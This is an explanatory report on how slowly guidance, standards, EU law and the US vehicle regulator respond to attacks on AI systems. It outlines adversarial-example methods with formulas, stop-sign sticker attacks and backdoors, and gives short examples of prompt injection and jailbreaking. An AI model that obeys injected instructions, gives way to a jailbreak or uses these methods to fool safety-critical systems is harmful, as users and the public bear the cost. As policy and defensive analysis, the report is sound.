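# How quickly governance responds to newly discovered attacks on AI systems

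## What counts as an attack, a response and a delay

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes a model behave in a way its developer or operator did not intend. The model is the program at the core of the system. It has learned from examples how to label a picture or continue a text, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Learning from examples gives attackers openings that conventional software does not. They can tamper with the examples or look for inputs on which the learned behaviour breaks down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the number of papers on such attacks between 2021 and July 2024 at more than 11,000.

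Governments, standards bodies and courts respond through instruments, meaning official guidance, technical standards, laws, regulators' orders and court rulings. A developer's own repair is not an instrument, because it binds nobody else and may disappear with the next version. The response delay is the time between a stated date in the history of the attack and a stated date in the history of the response.

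### Attacks, crimes and failures

If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera reads it as a speed limit sign, that is an attack. If the camera makes the same error because snow covers half the sign, the model has simply failed. Cloning a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is a different case, because the model works as its makers intended and the victim is the pensioner.

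Public debate tends to treat attacks on AI models and crimes committed using them together. For instance, a European Parliament research service briefing published on 30 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*, covers AI's part in fraud, phishing, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Most of it concerns crimes committed with a model's help. A law against deepfakes may do nothing about road signs altered to fool a model, so counting it as a response to attacks on models will make governments look quicker than they were.

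Failures with no attacker need the same care. Vassilev and colleagues leave them out of their taxonomy. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the relevant article, which covers these failures and attacks in separate paragraphs. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those caused by snow. Article 15(5) requires them to withstand attempts, such as those using stickers, by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

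Attacks are harder to separate from crimes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply to a provider who never intended such images, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for users who will try to get round them. A user who gets round them attacks the model and may, by the same act, commit a crime against a person. The part of the rule about circumvention is a response to the attack, and the rest is a response to the crime.

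### Five kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The stickers on the stop sign are a familiar example. Vassilev and colleagues also mention glasses that led a system to misidentify their wearers in high-security settings. In these cases, the attacker changes only the input, not the model.

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the finished model misbehaves. For example, some email filters learn from the messages people report as spam. If a shop's rival arranged for hundreds of accounts to report the shop's newsletters, the filter could eventually start throwing away the shop's invoices too.

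A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an office door with a camera might recognise staff correctly for months, but also open for anyone in a particular yellow hat. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by controlling the model's source code. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or people would become suspicious. This makes backdoors hard for a regulator to detect, because an inspector who tests the door with ordinary visitors will find that it works.

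The other two attacks matter most for language models, the models behind chatbots. An application gives the model its operator's instructions and the material to work on as a single run of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in the text, images or web pages the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's or user's wishes. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction for the assistant to forward her bank statements.

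A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts with which a user gets a model to break its developer's safety rules. For example, a chatbot refuses to write a cruel message to a classmate, so the user asks for the same words as dialogue in a school play and gets them. The user is the attacker here but was the victim in the inbox example, and a court or regulator will treat the two very differently.

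Official documents do not always make this distinction. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" both for instructions a user types in and for instructions hidden in outside material, and they class jailbreaks among the attacks a user carries out directly. Anyone looking for the first official mention of an attack therefore has to search for descriptions as well as names. The same applies to the AI Act. The list in Article 15(5) includes data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components and adversarial examples, but does not name prompt injection or jailbreaks. The phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could plausibly cover injected instructions. Jailbreaks fit less well, because the person responsible is often an ordinary account holder and only arguably an "unauthorised third party".

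### Instruments in order of force

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Public agencies, such as NIST in the United States | Nothing |
| Voluntary standard | Standards bodies, such as ISO internationally or CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in Europe | Nothing, unless a contract or customer demands it |
| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI at the European Commission's request; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Nothing directly, but a provider who follows it enjoys a legal presumption of compliance |
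| Law adopted | Legislatures; in the EU, the Parliament and the Council | Nothing yet |
| Law applying | The same legislatures, from the application date | The duty binds |
| Enforcement | Regulators and courts | A named party must pay, stop or change something |

The responses with the least legal force are purely advisory. NIST's taxonomy carries a notice that it is voluntary and does not have "the force or effect of law". The EU's codes of practice for AI have slightly more force. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, they have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, although developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

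Standards bodies write voluntary standards with industry, researchers and other interested groups, and a good standard can change practice without legal force. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, is a recent example. Even a respected standard may be unsuitable for meeting a legal duty. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation, has different goals and definitions from the AI Act, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as the reason for ordering a new standard.

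European law relies heavily on standards, even though they are called "voluntary". The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. Article 15 follows this approach. It requires defences against attack to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but gives no further detail. A company that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, cannot tell from the article how many altered images in a thousand may fool its product before the product is unlawful.

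There is a decent reason for the vagueness, since a statute that named a particular defence could end up requiring companies to install something attackers had already beaten. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. They add that developers adopt many defences because they seem to work, and that the next attack discovered may defeat them.

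So the detail has to come from a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission, it first sends a request to the standards bodies. For AI, the drafting is done by JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text. Once the standard is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider who follows the cited standard can presume that the product meets the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standard has no special legal status until it is cited, and that citation typically takes months or even years.

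The first AI Act standard to complete the route is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, 94 days later. But EN 18286 concerns quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption it gives is for Article 17 of the Act, so it does not help the X-ray company with Article 15. The standard that would help, on the cybersecurity of AI systems, was still a draft when DIN (2026), the German standards institute, put it out for comment until 15 July 2026. The summary on StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats much of Article 15(5) and says the standard will provide the missing "objective criteria". These will be hard to write. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*,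 analyse several obstacles, including the stochastic behaviour of AI systems. The same input can produce different outputs, so passing a test once proves little.

Late standards have already helped delay the law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk duties, including Article 15, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Legislators cited delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. The earlier of the new dates is 1,218 days after the Act entered into force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start whether or not the standards are ready.

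Even measuring to the date a law starts to apply can slightly understate the delay. A high-risk system already on the market by then is generally exempt from the new duties until its provider significantly changes the design, so an old model with an old weakness could lawfully stay on sale for years.

Enforcement is the top rung. A delay to enforcement ends only when an authority issues an order or fine, or a court rules. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but having that power does not count as enforcement. The rungs rank responses by force, not by the order in which they happen. For example, a judge can apply an old statute on fraud or computer misuse to a new attack long before legislators have heard of it.

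### Seven dates and an invented attack

Seven dates are enough to describe the history of an attack and of the response to it.

1. **First paper:** the day the earliest public version of a paper describing the attack appears. Preprints count, since officials can read them as soon as anyone else can.
2. **First working attack on a deployed product:** the day someone makes public that the attack works on something people already buy or use. It may be a researcher's demonstration or a real crime.
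3. **First official document that names the attack:** the day a public body publishes guidance, a report or a warning that names it or describes it unmistakably.
4. **First standard:** the day a recognised standards body publishes a finished standard with requirements on the attack. Drafts do not count. A later citation as a harmonised standard is a separate event.
5. **Law adopted:** the day a legislature adopts a text whose wording covers the attack.
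6. **Law applying:** the day that duty begins to bind.
7. **First enforcement:** the day a regulator or court first issues an order, fine or ruling over such an attack, under any law, including one older than the attack.

To see how these dates affect a delay, suppose pharmacies use cameras with an AI model to check that each packet holds the right tablets, and a pattern printed on the packet makes the model approve the wrong tablets. The attack and all its dates are invented.

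| Event | Date | Days since first paper |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 1 March 2014 | 0 |
| First working attack on a pharmacy camera on sale | 1 March 2018 | 1,461 |
| First official document: a health agency's warning | 1 March 2020 | 2,192 |
| First standard | 1 September 2021 | 2,741 |
| Law adopted | 1 March 2022 | 2,922 |
| Law applying | 1 March 2024 | 3,653 |
| First enforcement: a fine on a manufacturer | 1 March 2025 | 4,018 |

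The table gives two dates for the attack and five for the response, so the delay can be measured in ten ways. The shortest delay is two years (731 days), from the first demonstration of the attack on a real camera to the health agency's warning to pharmacies. The longest is eleven years (4,018 days), from the first paper to the first fine. The health minister can correctly cite the shortest delay, and a lawyer for an injured patient can correctly cite the longest.

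Much of the gap between the two figures has little to do with slow officials. For the first four years, the attack existed only in laboratories. Another two years passed between the law's adoption and its application because the legislature gave manufacturers time to adapt. It is debatable whether the delay should be measured from the paper's publication. An alert agency could have acted on the paper once it was public, but no agency can treat every one of 11,000 papers as a warning, and the important ones are much easier to identify afterwards.

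The end date of the delay is also disputable. The 2020 warning told pharmacies what to look for but didn't require anyone to act on it. The 2025 fine shows that the law could be enforced, but its date depended on when somebody broke the law and got caught. If every manufacturer had complied at once, there would have been no fine, and the delay measured this way would never have ended. Measuring the lag with a single number, as the proposed Governance Lag Index would, requires first deciding which events mark its start and end. Even then, the end event may not have happened yet. On 1 March 2023, an observer could have said only that the delay from paper to enforcement was at least nine years.

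## Adversarial examples: from a 2013 paper to a European duty that starts in 2027

On 21 December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posted the first version of *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Neural networks are models made of many layers of simple calculations, and by then they outperformed other methods at recognising images and speech. The researchers found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. The same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

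### How a small change fools a model

To a computer, a picture is a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Szegedy and colleagues' method starts with a picture, x, and a wrong label chosen in advance, l. It then searches for the smallest change, r, that makes the model, f, give that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖ is the overall size of the change, and x + r must still be a valid picture. For a photograph of a panda, the method might look for the faintest pattern that changes the answer to "bus". The search takes a lot of computing because the computer must solve a new problem for every picture.

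A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much cheaper method. They fixed the size of the change in advance and asked which change of that size would raise the model's error the most. Their "fast gradient sign method" answers in a single step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the model's error on picture x when the correct label is y, and θ stands for everything the model has learned. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the error, and by how much. The method ignores the size of each effect and changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error. Together, these changes form η, the pattern to add to the picture.

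Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a faint pattern has such a large effect. Much of a neural network's computation is close to multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and the average weight is 0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.007 shifts the total by 0.0007, a negligible amount. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.007, each in the direction that raises the total, shifts it by 7. Random changes of the same size have very little effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

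The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a much larger ε of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. People can still read such digits easily. A simple model got 99.9% of them wrong. A more advanced one got 89.4% wrong and assigned its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. When the researchers also trained that kind of model on altered digits, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%, though its confidence in its wrong answers remained very high.

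For a regulator, the most useful part of the formula is ε, the size of the change. Two laboratories that use the same ε can measure a model's error rate and compare their results. A crude test therefore existed by December 2014. It did not establish which ε was right for a medical scanner or a passport gate, and a model that scored well could still be vulnerable to a different method of attack.

The weakness has persisted despite more than a decade of attempted repairs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concludes that most convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, are vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to their inputs.

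### Spam filters and the case for an earlier start

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to 2004, not 2013, and complain that neural network researchers kept rediscovering things that security researchers already knew. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied attacks on spam filters. A spammer could get past a simple filter by changing a few well-chosen words without making the message unreadable. Biggio and Roli also mention earlier work in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of a plastic-like material.

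Biggio has a claim of his own. Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* at a conference in 2013 and posted a copy online in 2017. They attacked software that detects malicious PDF files, and they stated the attacker's problem like this:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

The attacker starts with a malicious file, x₀, and wants a version, x, with the lowest possible maliciousness score, g(x). The distance, d, between the two files may not exceed the limit, d_max. The limit matters because a PDF has to keep working as an attack. The attacker can add content, for instance, but cannot simply delete parts. Goodfellow and colleagues solved the same kind of problem a year later, looking for the greatest possible error within a fixed limit on the change. Szegedy and colleagues' formula looks for the smallest change that works and has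 no such limit.

Counting from the PDF paper would add less than a year to any delay. Counting from 2004 would add at least 3,277 days, or almost nine years, even with a start on the last day of that year. The delay to 2 December 2027, when the European duty first applies, would then be at least 8,371 days.

There is still a good case for judging governments from December 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues' paper made the weakness of image models public, rather than from the earlier attacks on spam filters. The companies that ran spam filters suffered from those attacks themselves, so they had strong reason to respond without a law. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began hiding their text inside images in 2005. As the volume grew over the next two years, filter makers responded with lists of known spam images and with software that could read text in pictures. When an image model is used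 in a hospital or at a border, however, the person who suffers from its mistakes is usually not the one who chose it.

### Four NIST documents in less than six years

NIST published its first attempt to name and classify these attacks on 30 October 2019, 2,139 days after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. In *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 35-page draft, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) drew on more than a dozen research papers to write a classification and a glossary. They wanted to create a common vocabulary that later standards could use. They put adversarial examples under "evasion", with separate entries for one-step and repeated methods. They did not try to estimate how likely the attacks were or how much harm they might do.

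The draft gives 16 December 2019 as the deadline for comments, but the publication page for NIST (2019) gives 30 January 2020, presumably after an extension. NIST never finalised the draft. On 8 March 2023, 1,225 days after releasing it, the agency withdrew it and issued a replacement, which was open for comment until 30 September.

Oprea and Vassilev, who wrote the replacement draft, noted that a search for papers on such attacks returned more than 5,000 from 2021 and 2022 alone. They reorganised the classification around the stage of learning at which an attack happens and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST published the final version on 4 January 2024, 302 days after the replacement draft.

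NIST's document history lists the January 2024 text as final, but when the 2025 edition came out, NIST announced that it had finalised the guidelines. NIST's editorial board approved the 2025 edition on 20 March 2025, while the agency's publication record gives the date as 24 March. The later date is 4,111 days after the 2013 paper.

In a presentation on the series, Vassilev calls it "a foundational standard" that NIST maintains annually, with another edition planned. The series is easy to revise because it has no legal force, so NIST can change a definition without a legislative vote. The two finished editions came out 445 days apart.

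### What Article 15(5) demands, and when

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace the EU's concern with attacks on AI systems to ethics guidelines from 2019. An expert group appointed by the Commission wrote the guidelines, which called for resilience against attacks as part of "technical robustness". A Commission white paper repeated the idea in 2020. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, placing attacks under cybersecurity instead of robustness. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024.

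Article 15(5) requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It lists poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (which try to extract the training data or the model itself) and "model flaws". The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

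The article doesn't require a system to withstand every attack. Nolte and colleagues read the word "appropriate" as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot do so. Some risk may remain if it is acceptable given the system's purpose and the state of the art. An altered scan could therefore deceive a hospital even if its software provider had fully complied with the law.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duty by 16 months for uses such as recruitment. For AI in products such as medical devices, which originally had until 2 August 2027, it added a year. The full sequence looks like this:

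| Event | Date | Days since 21 December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's first draft taxonomy | 30 October 2019 | 2,139 |
| Commission proposes the AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 2,678 |
| NIST's replacement draft | 8 March 2023 | 3,364 |
| NIST's final taxonomy | 4 January 2024 | 3,666 |
| Parliament and Council sign the AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 3,827 |
| NIST's 2025 edition | 24 March 2025 | 4,111 |
| Draft European standard goes out for comment | May 2026 | 4,514 to 4,544 |
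| Original application date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 4,607 |
| Original application date for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 4,972 |
| New application date for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 5,094 |
| New application date for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 5,338 |

The postponement accounts for only 487 of the 5,094 days from the paper to the first application date. Without it, the duty would still have started more than twelve years after the paper. The longest stretch was the 2,139 days before NIST's first draft. The EU institutions took another 1,149 days to turn the Commission's proposal into law, and the law originally gave companies at least 780 days to prepare.

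Governments can't fairly be blamed for the whole of that early delay, because a 2015 law requiring image models to resist adversarial examples would have demanded something nobody knew how to build. Even the specially trained model misread more than one in six digits altered by a method it had been trained to resist. Governments could reasonably have required testing and disclosure of the results years before they could have required resistance, since the one-step method was already public.

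### Unclear terms

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 will be hard to apply because its terms differ from those used by the people who build the systems. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but the Act uses "robustness" for accidents, so an engineer who looks up the word will find the wrong duty. One of the Act's recitals, however, still lists attacks under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues think is a remnant of the 2019 guidelines.

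The AI Act's narrow meaning of "cybersecurity" also clashes with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, where the word covers accidental causes as well as deliberate ones. The two laws are supposed to work together, and a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

The level of protection also differs, since high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Read literally, this means that the maker of a camera covered by both paragraphs must do more to protect it against snow than against adversarial stickers. Nolte and colleagues suggest that legislators may have been more lenient about attacks because providers have less control over them. That explanation makes sense for software faults but not for errors caused by weather,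 which providers don't control either.

Robustness is also hard to measure. Researchers often measure it by how far a model's accuracy falls when they alter its inputs, so a provider can make a model look more robust by choosing a favourable measure of accuracy. They usually test a model on its own, but the Act regulates the whole system, including its sensors, databases and user interface. A weak model might be acceptable if another component catches most altered images before they reach it. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component and then combine the results, but the Act does not explain how. It also does not define "consistent" performance, and "model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning.

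The usual reply is that a law should name the classes of attack and leave the tests to standards. Much of Nolte and colleagues' advice likewise consists of questions for the standards writers to settle. The history of adversarial examples gives this reply some support. If legislators had made the fast gradient sign method the official test in 2014, companies could have trained their models to pass it while leaving those models exposed to other methods. A broad legal definition, such as "inputs designed to cause mistakes", does not go out of date in the same way. But leaving the tests to standards only helps companies if the standards contain usable tests.

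### The draft standard, step by step

According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission requested standards for the AI Act by 30 April 2025. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026, more than a year later. It sets out a sequence of steps, which the X-ray software company from the previous section can illustrate.

The company would first describe its software's purpose, the conditions in which hospitals use it and the assets that need protection, such as the model and the training images. It would then identify vulnerabilities, the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. One would be that a faint pattern on an X-ray can change the reading. Next it would identify threats, such as a fraudster who alters images to support false insurance claims. From these it would work out which risks are relevant and which it can accept, and use the results in the wider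 risk management that the AI Act requires.

The largest part of the draft covers measures. It sets separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks that use adversarial examples, as it does for data poisoning. The company might train its model on altered X-rays to prevent errors, and flag suspicious images to detect attempts. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time, so the company might also have a radiologist review every flagged image before treatment begins.

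The company would then have to test whether the measures work. The draft covers when to test during a system's life and includes red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The part on adversarial testing covers how to choose relevant attacks, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Those assumptions can change the result completely. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues distinguished between an attacker who knows everything about a model and one who has to practise on a substitute. A company that tests only against the second kind may get a misleadingly good score.

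Finally, the results have to meet acceptance criteria, and the company has to document the whole process. The company needs the criteria most, but the "Acceptance criteria" section takes up less than a page. That is enough room for a method of choosing thresholds, but hardly for a threshold for every kind of high-risk product. The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" but gives no figure for how small, so the provider may well have to choose the limit, ε.

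The drafters also let providers use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify it in the technical documentation. They state that no set of measures can guarantee protection against all attacks. Both points are reasonable given the state of the research, but they mean that two companies could follow the same standard and sell products with quite different resistance to attack. If the Commission cites the standard, both companies would be presumed to comply.

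However, the draft shows how a standard can fill gaps in a law. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15(5) names, and includes a short section on threats to generative models. The drafters were able to add these without amending the Act.

The draft carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. Comments in Germany were due by 15 July 2026, 505 days before the first application date and 749 days before the date for medical devices. Within that time, the committee has to resolve the comments and publish a final text, and the Commission has to assess and cite it. Companies then need time to run the tests and fix any problems they find. If the standard is late again, the duty will begin anyway, and the X-ray company will have to decide what counts as "appropriate" and defend that decision to an authority that has no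 agreed test either.

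## Altered road signs and hacked cars: a sector that already had a regulator

On 21 July 2015, *Wired* magazine reported that security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. Two days later, the manufacturer agreed to recall about 1.4 million vehicles. In July 2017, other researchers showed that a few stickers could make a neural network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Cars that make this mistake fall under the same US regulator as the Jeep, but no comparable recall followed.

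Miller and Valasek exploited ordinary software rather than an AI system, but their attack is still a useful comparison because a regulator already had the power to act. An obvious explanation for a slow government response to a new attack is that nobody has that power, and that explanation doesn't apply here.

### The Jeep recall

The Jeep's radio had a mobile internet connection and an open communications port. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, told the regulator that the radio accepted commands through that port without checking who had sent them. Through the radio, the researchers could reach the rest of the car. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a copy of the regulator's later summary, lists the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition among the systems they affected. Automotive Fleet reports that they shut off the engine while the car was on a highway.

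The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, manufacturers must recall vehicles with a safety defect, and NHTSA can order a recall if they refuse. On the day the article appeared, NHTSA asked FCA US to carry out its planned repair as a safety recall. The company agreed on 23 July without being ordered to, but denied that the flaw was a "defect" under the Act. In its *Important Safety Recall* letter to owners, it nevertheless said that a defect existed. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that the company acted under government pressure. NHTSA's head, Mark Rosekind, said the recall "sets an important precedent" for security flaws, according to Carrier Management (2015).

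The recall came two days after the article, but the company had known about the flaw for much longer. A contractor had found it in January 2014, 538 to 568 days before the recall. The radio's supplier started work on a repair immediately, and new vehicles had improved radios from July 2014. No software update was available for older vehicles until 16 July 2015, five days before the article. By then the company had also decided to email and write to their owners about it. On 22 and 23 July, the mobile network closed the port remotely, which removed the known long-range risk without any action by owners.

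The repair was therefore ready before NHTSA asked for a recall. NHTSA's main contribution was supervision. On 24 July it opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked and whether other vehicles had the same weakness. In August the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) put the original recall at 1,416,376 vehicles. The company had to report its progress every quarter. According to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report* (2017), it had repaired about 75% of those vehicles by its April 2016 report and nearly 99% by July 2017. An optional update might have reached far fewer vehicles.

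### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who wants to fool a car's camera usually has to alter the sign itself, because they cannot edit the picture the camera takes. The alteration has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Changes too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for the camera to detect.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, dealt with these problems by searching for one visible pattern that would work across many photographs of the same sign:

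minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

Here δ is the change to the sign, and the mask, M, confines it to a few patches that people might mistake for graffiti. Each xᵢ is a different photograph, and Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign's position in it. J is low when the model, f, outputs the attacker's chosen label, y*, such as "speed limit 45". NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets the weight given to keeping the change small.

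The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a smartphone on the car from about 250 feet away, and checked every tenth frame. They used two networks they had built themselves, one trained on American signs and the other mostly on German ones.

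| Test | Network trained on American signs | Network trained mostly on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from fixed positions | 100% | 80% |
| Video frames from a moving car | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Photographs with less careful cropping | 70% | 60% |

The percentages show how often the network gave the speed limit the researchers had chosen. With less careful cropping, it gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any wrong answer at a stop sign is dangerous. Even in the 15 photographs behind the 100% figure, the network's confidence in the speed limit was only 37% to 79%, and in one of them "stop" was just six percentage points behind.

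These results did not show that any car on sale had the weakness. The researchers had full access to both networks, and for the first two tests they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. A real car must first find the sign in a street scene, using a detector. In a 2017 reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu and colleagues tested the stickers on standard detectors and found that they did not fool them. Eykholt's team, which had shared its data with Lu and colleagues, later reported that an improved version of the attack fooled a detector.

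A model could pass a laboratory test that allows only small changes to the image (a small ε) and still misread a stop sign with stickers on it, because the stickers change a few parts of it a great deal.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), published two years after the sticker paper, claims the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader. The researchers had no access to the car's model, but their printed signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions. If that claim is correct, NIST's first draft taxonomy came within about four months of the first attack on a product, though almost six years after the 2013 paper.

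*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks from earlier papers worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success rates were much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many cars store a sign in memory once they have recognised it. If a car has read a stop sign correctly from 50 metres away, misreading it at 20 metres may make no difference.

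A test published in November 2025 was more successful. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, researchers altered signs to try to make production cars from leading brands detect a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that wasn't there. They drove each car past the altered sign ten times, clearing its memory between runs, and reported an overall success rate of 97%.

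That is strong evidence that sign readers in production cars remain vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of danger. The researchers counted a run as successful when the false sign appeared on the dashboard or central screen, and did not measure whether the car braked. They also tested on a sunny afternoon, and at least one of the cars could not recognise stop signs at all, so the result is little evidence about the stop-sign attack that made the subject famous. A 2026 car that drives itself may combine the camera's reading with maps and other sensors, so a dashboard test cannot show how it would behave.

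Attackers now have more methods. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025), a research review, includes attacks that use lasers or shadows and do not require knowledge of the model's inner workings. These attacks might leave nothing on the sign for an inspector to find later.

### Why the recall power was not enough

Neither the altered road signs nor the Jeep attack had any known victims, so a lack of victims cannot explain why NHTSA treated the two problems differently. When the agency opened its inquiry, its *ODI Resume* (2015) recorded no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration. The agency later reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the *Wired* article, and confirmed none.

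The lack of a simple repair explains more. The mobile network could close the Jeep's open port in two days, but nobody knows how to close the equivalent gap in an image model. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by checking signs against a map, or could switch off sign reading. But NHTSA would first have had to decide how many altered signs a car may misread before it is defective, and no standard set that limit.

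NHTSA also had no particular car to recall in 2017. Miller and Valasek had attacked a model that people could buy, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had attacked their own networks. This was a good reason to wait, but it is much weaker now that researchers have fooled production cars.

Two other differences probably mattered. The Jeep flaw could be exploited from far away and existed in more than a million vehicles, while a sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it. Also, a driver can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard but could do little about a stranger controlling the brakes. Relying on the driver to catch errors is reasonable when a feature only displays signs, but it isn't possible in a car without a driver.

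The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that a recall power is not enough for a quick response. NHTSA could act on the Jeep within days because it had a specific vehicle, a specific flaw and a repair that the company had been preparing for 18 months.

### What the vehicle rules require

A recall deals with vehicles already on the road, while approval rules could require manufacturers to test how a car responds to altered signs before it goes on sale. In Europe, that requirement would come from vehicle legislation, because the AI Act largely leaves cars to that legislation and does not apply Article 15 to them directly. None of the main rules and standards appears to set a fixed test against altered signs.

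| Rule or standard | Force and date | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it; all new vehicles since July 2024 | A process for managing cyber risk, and tests of the manufacturer's own defences |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary standard, 2021 | A process for managing cyber risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, 2024 | A process for making AI components safe |
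| UN Regulation 185 | In force from 30 January 2027 at the earliest | A documented case that an automated car is safe, supported by tests |

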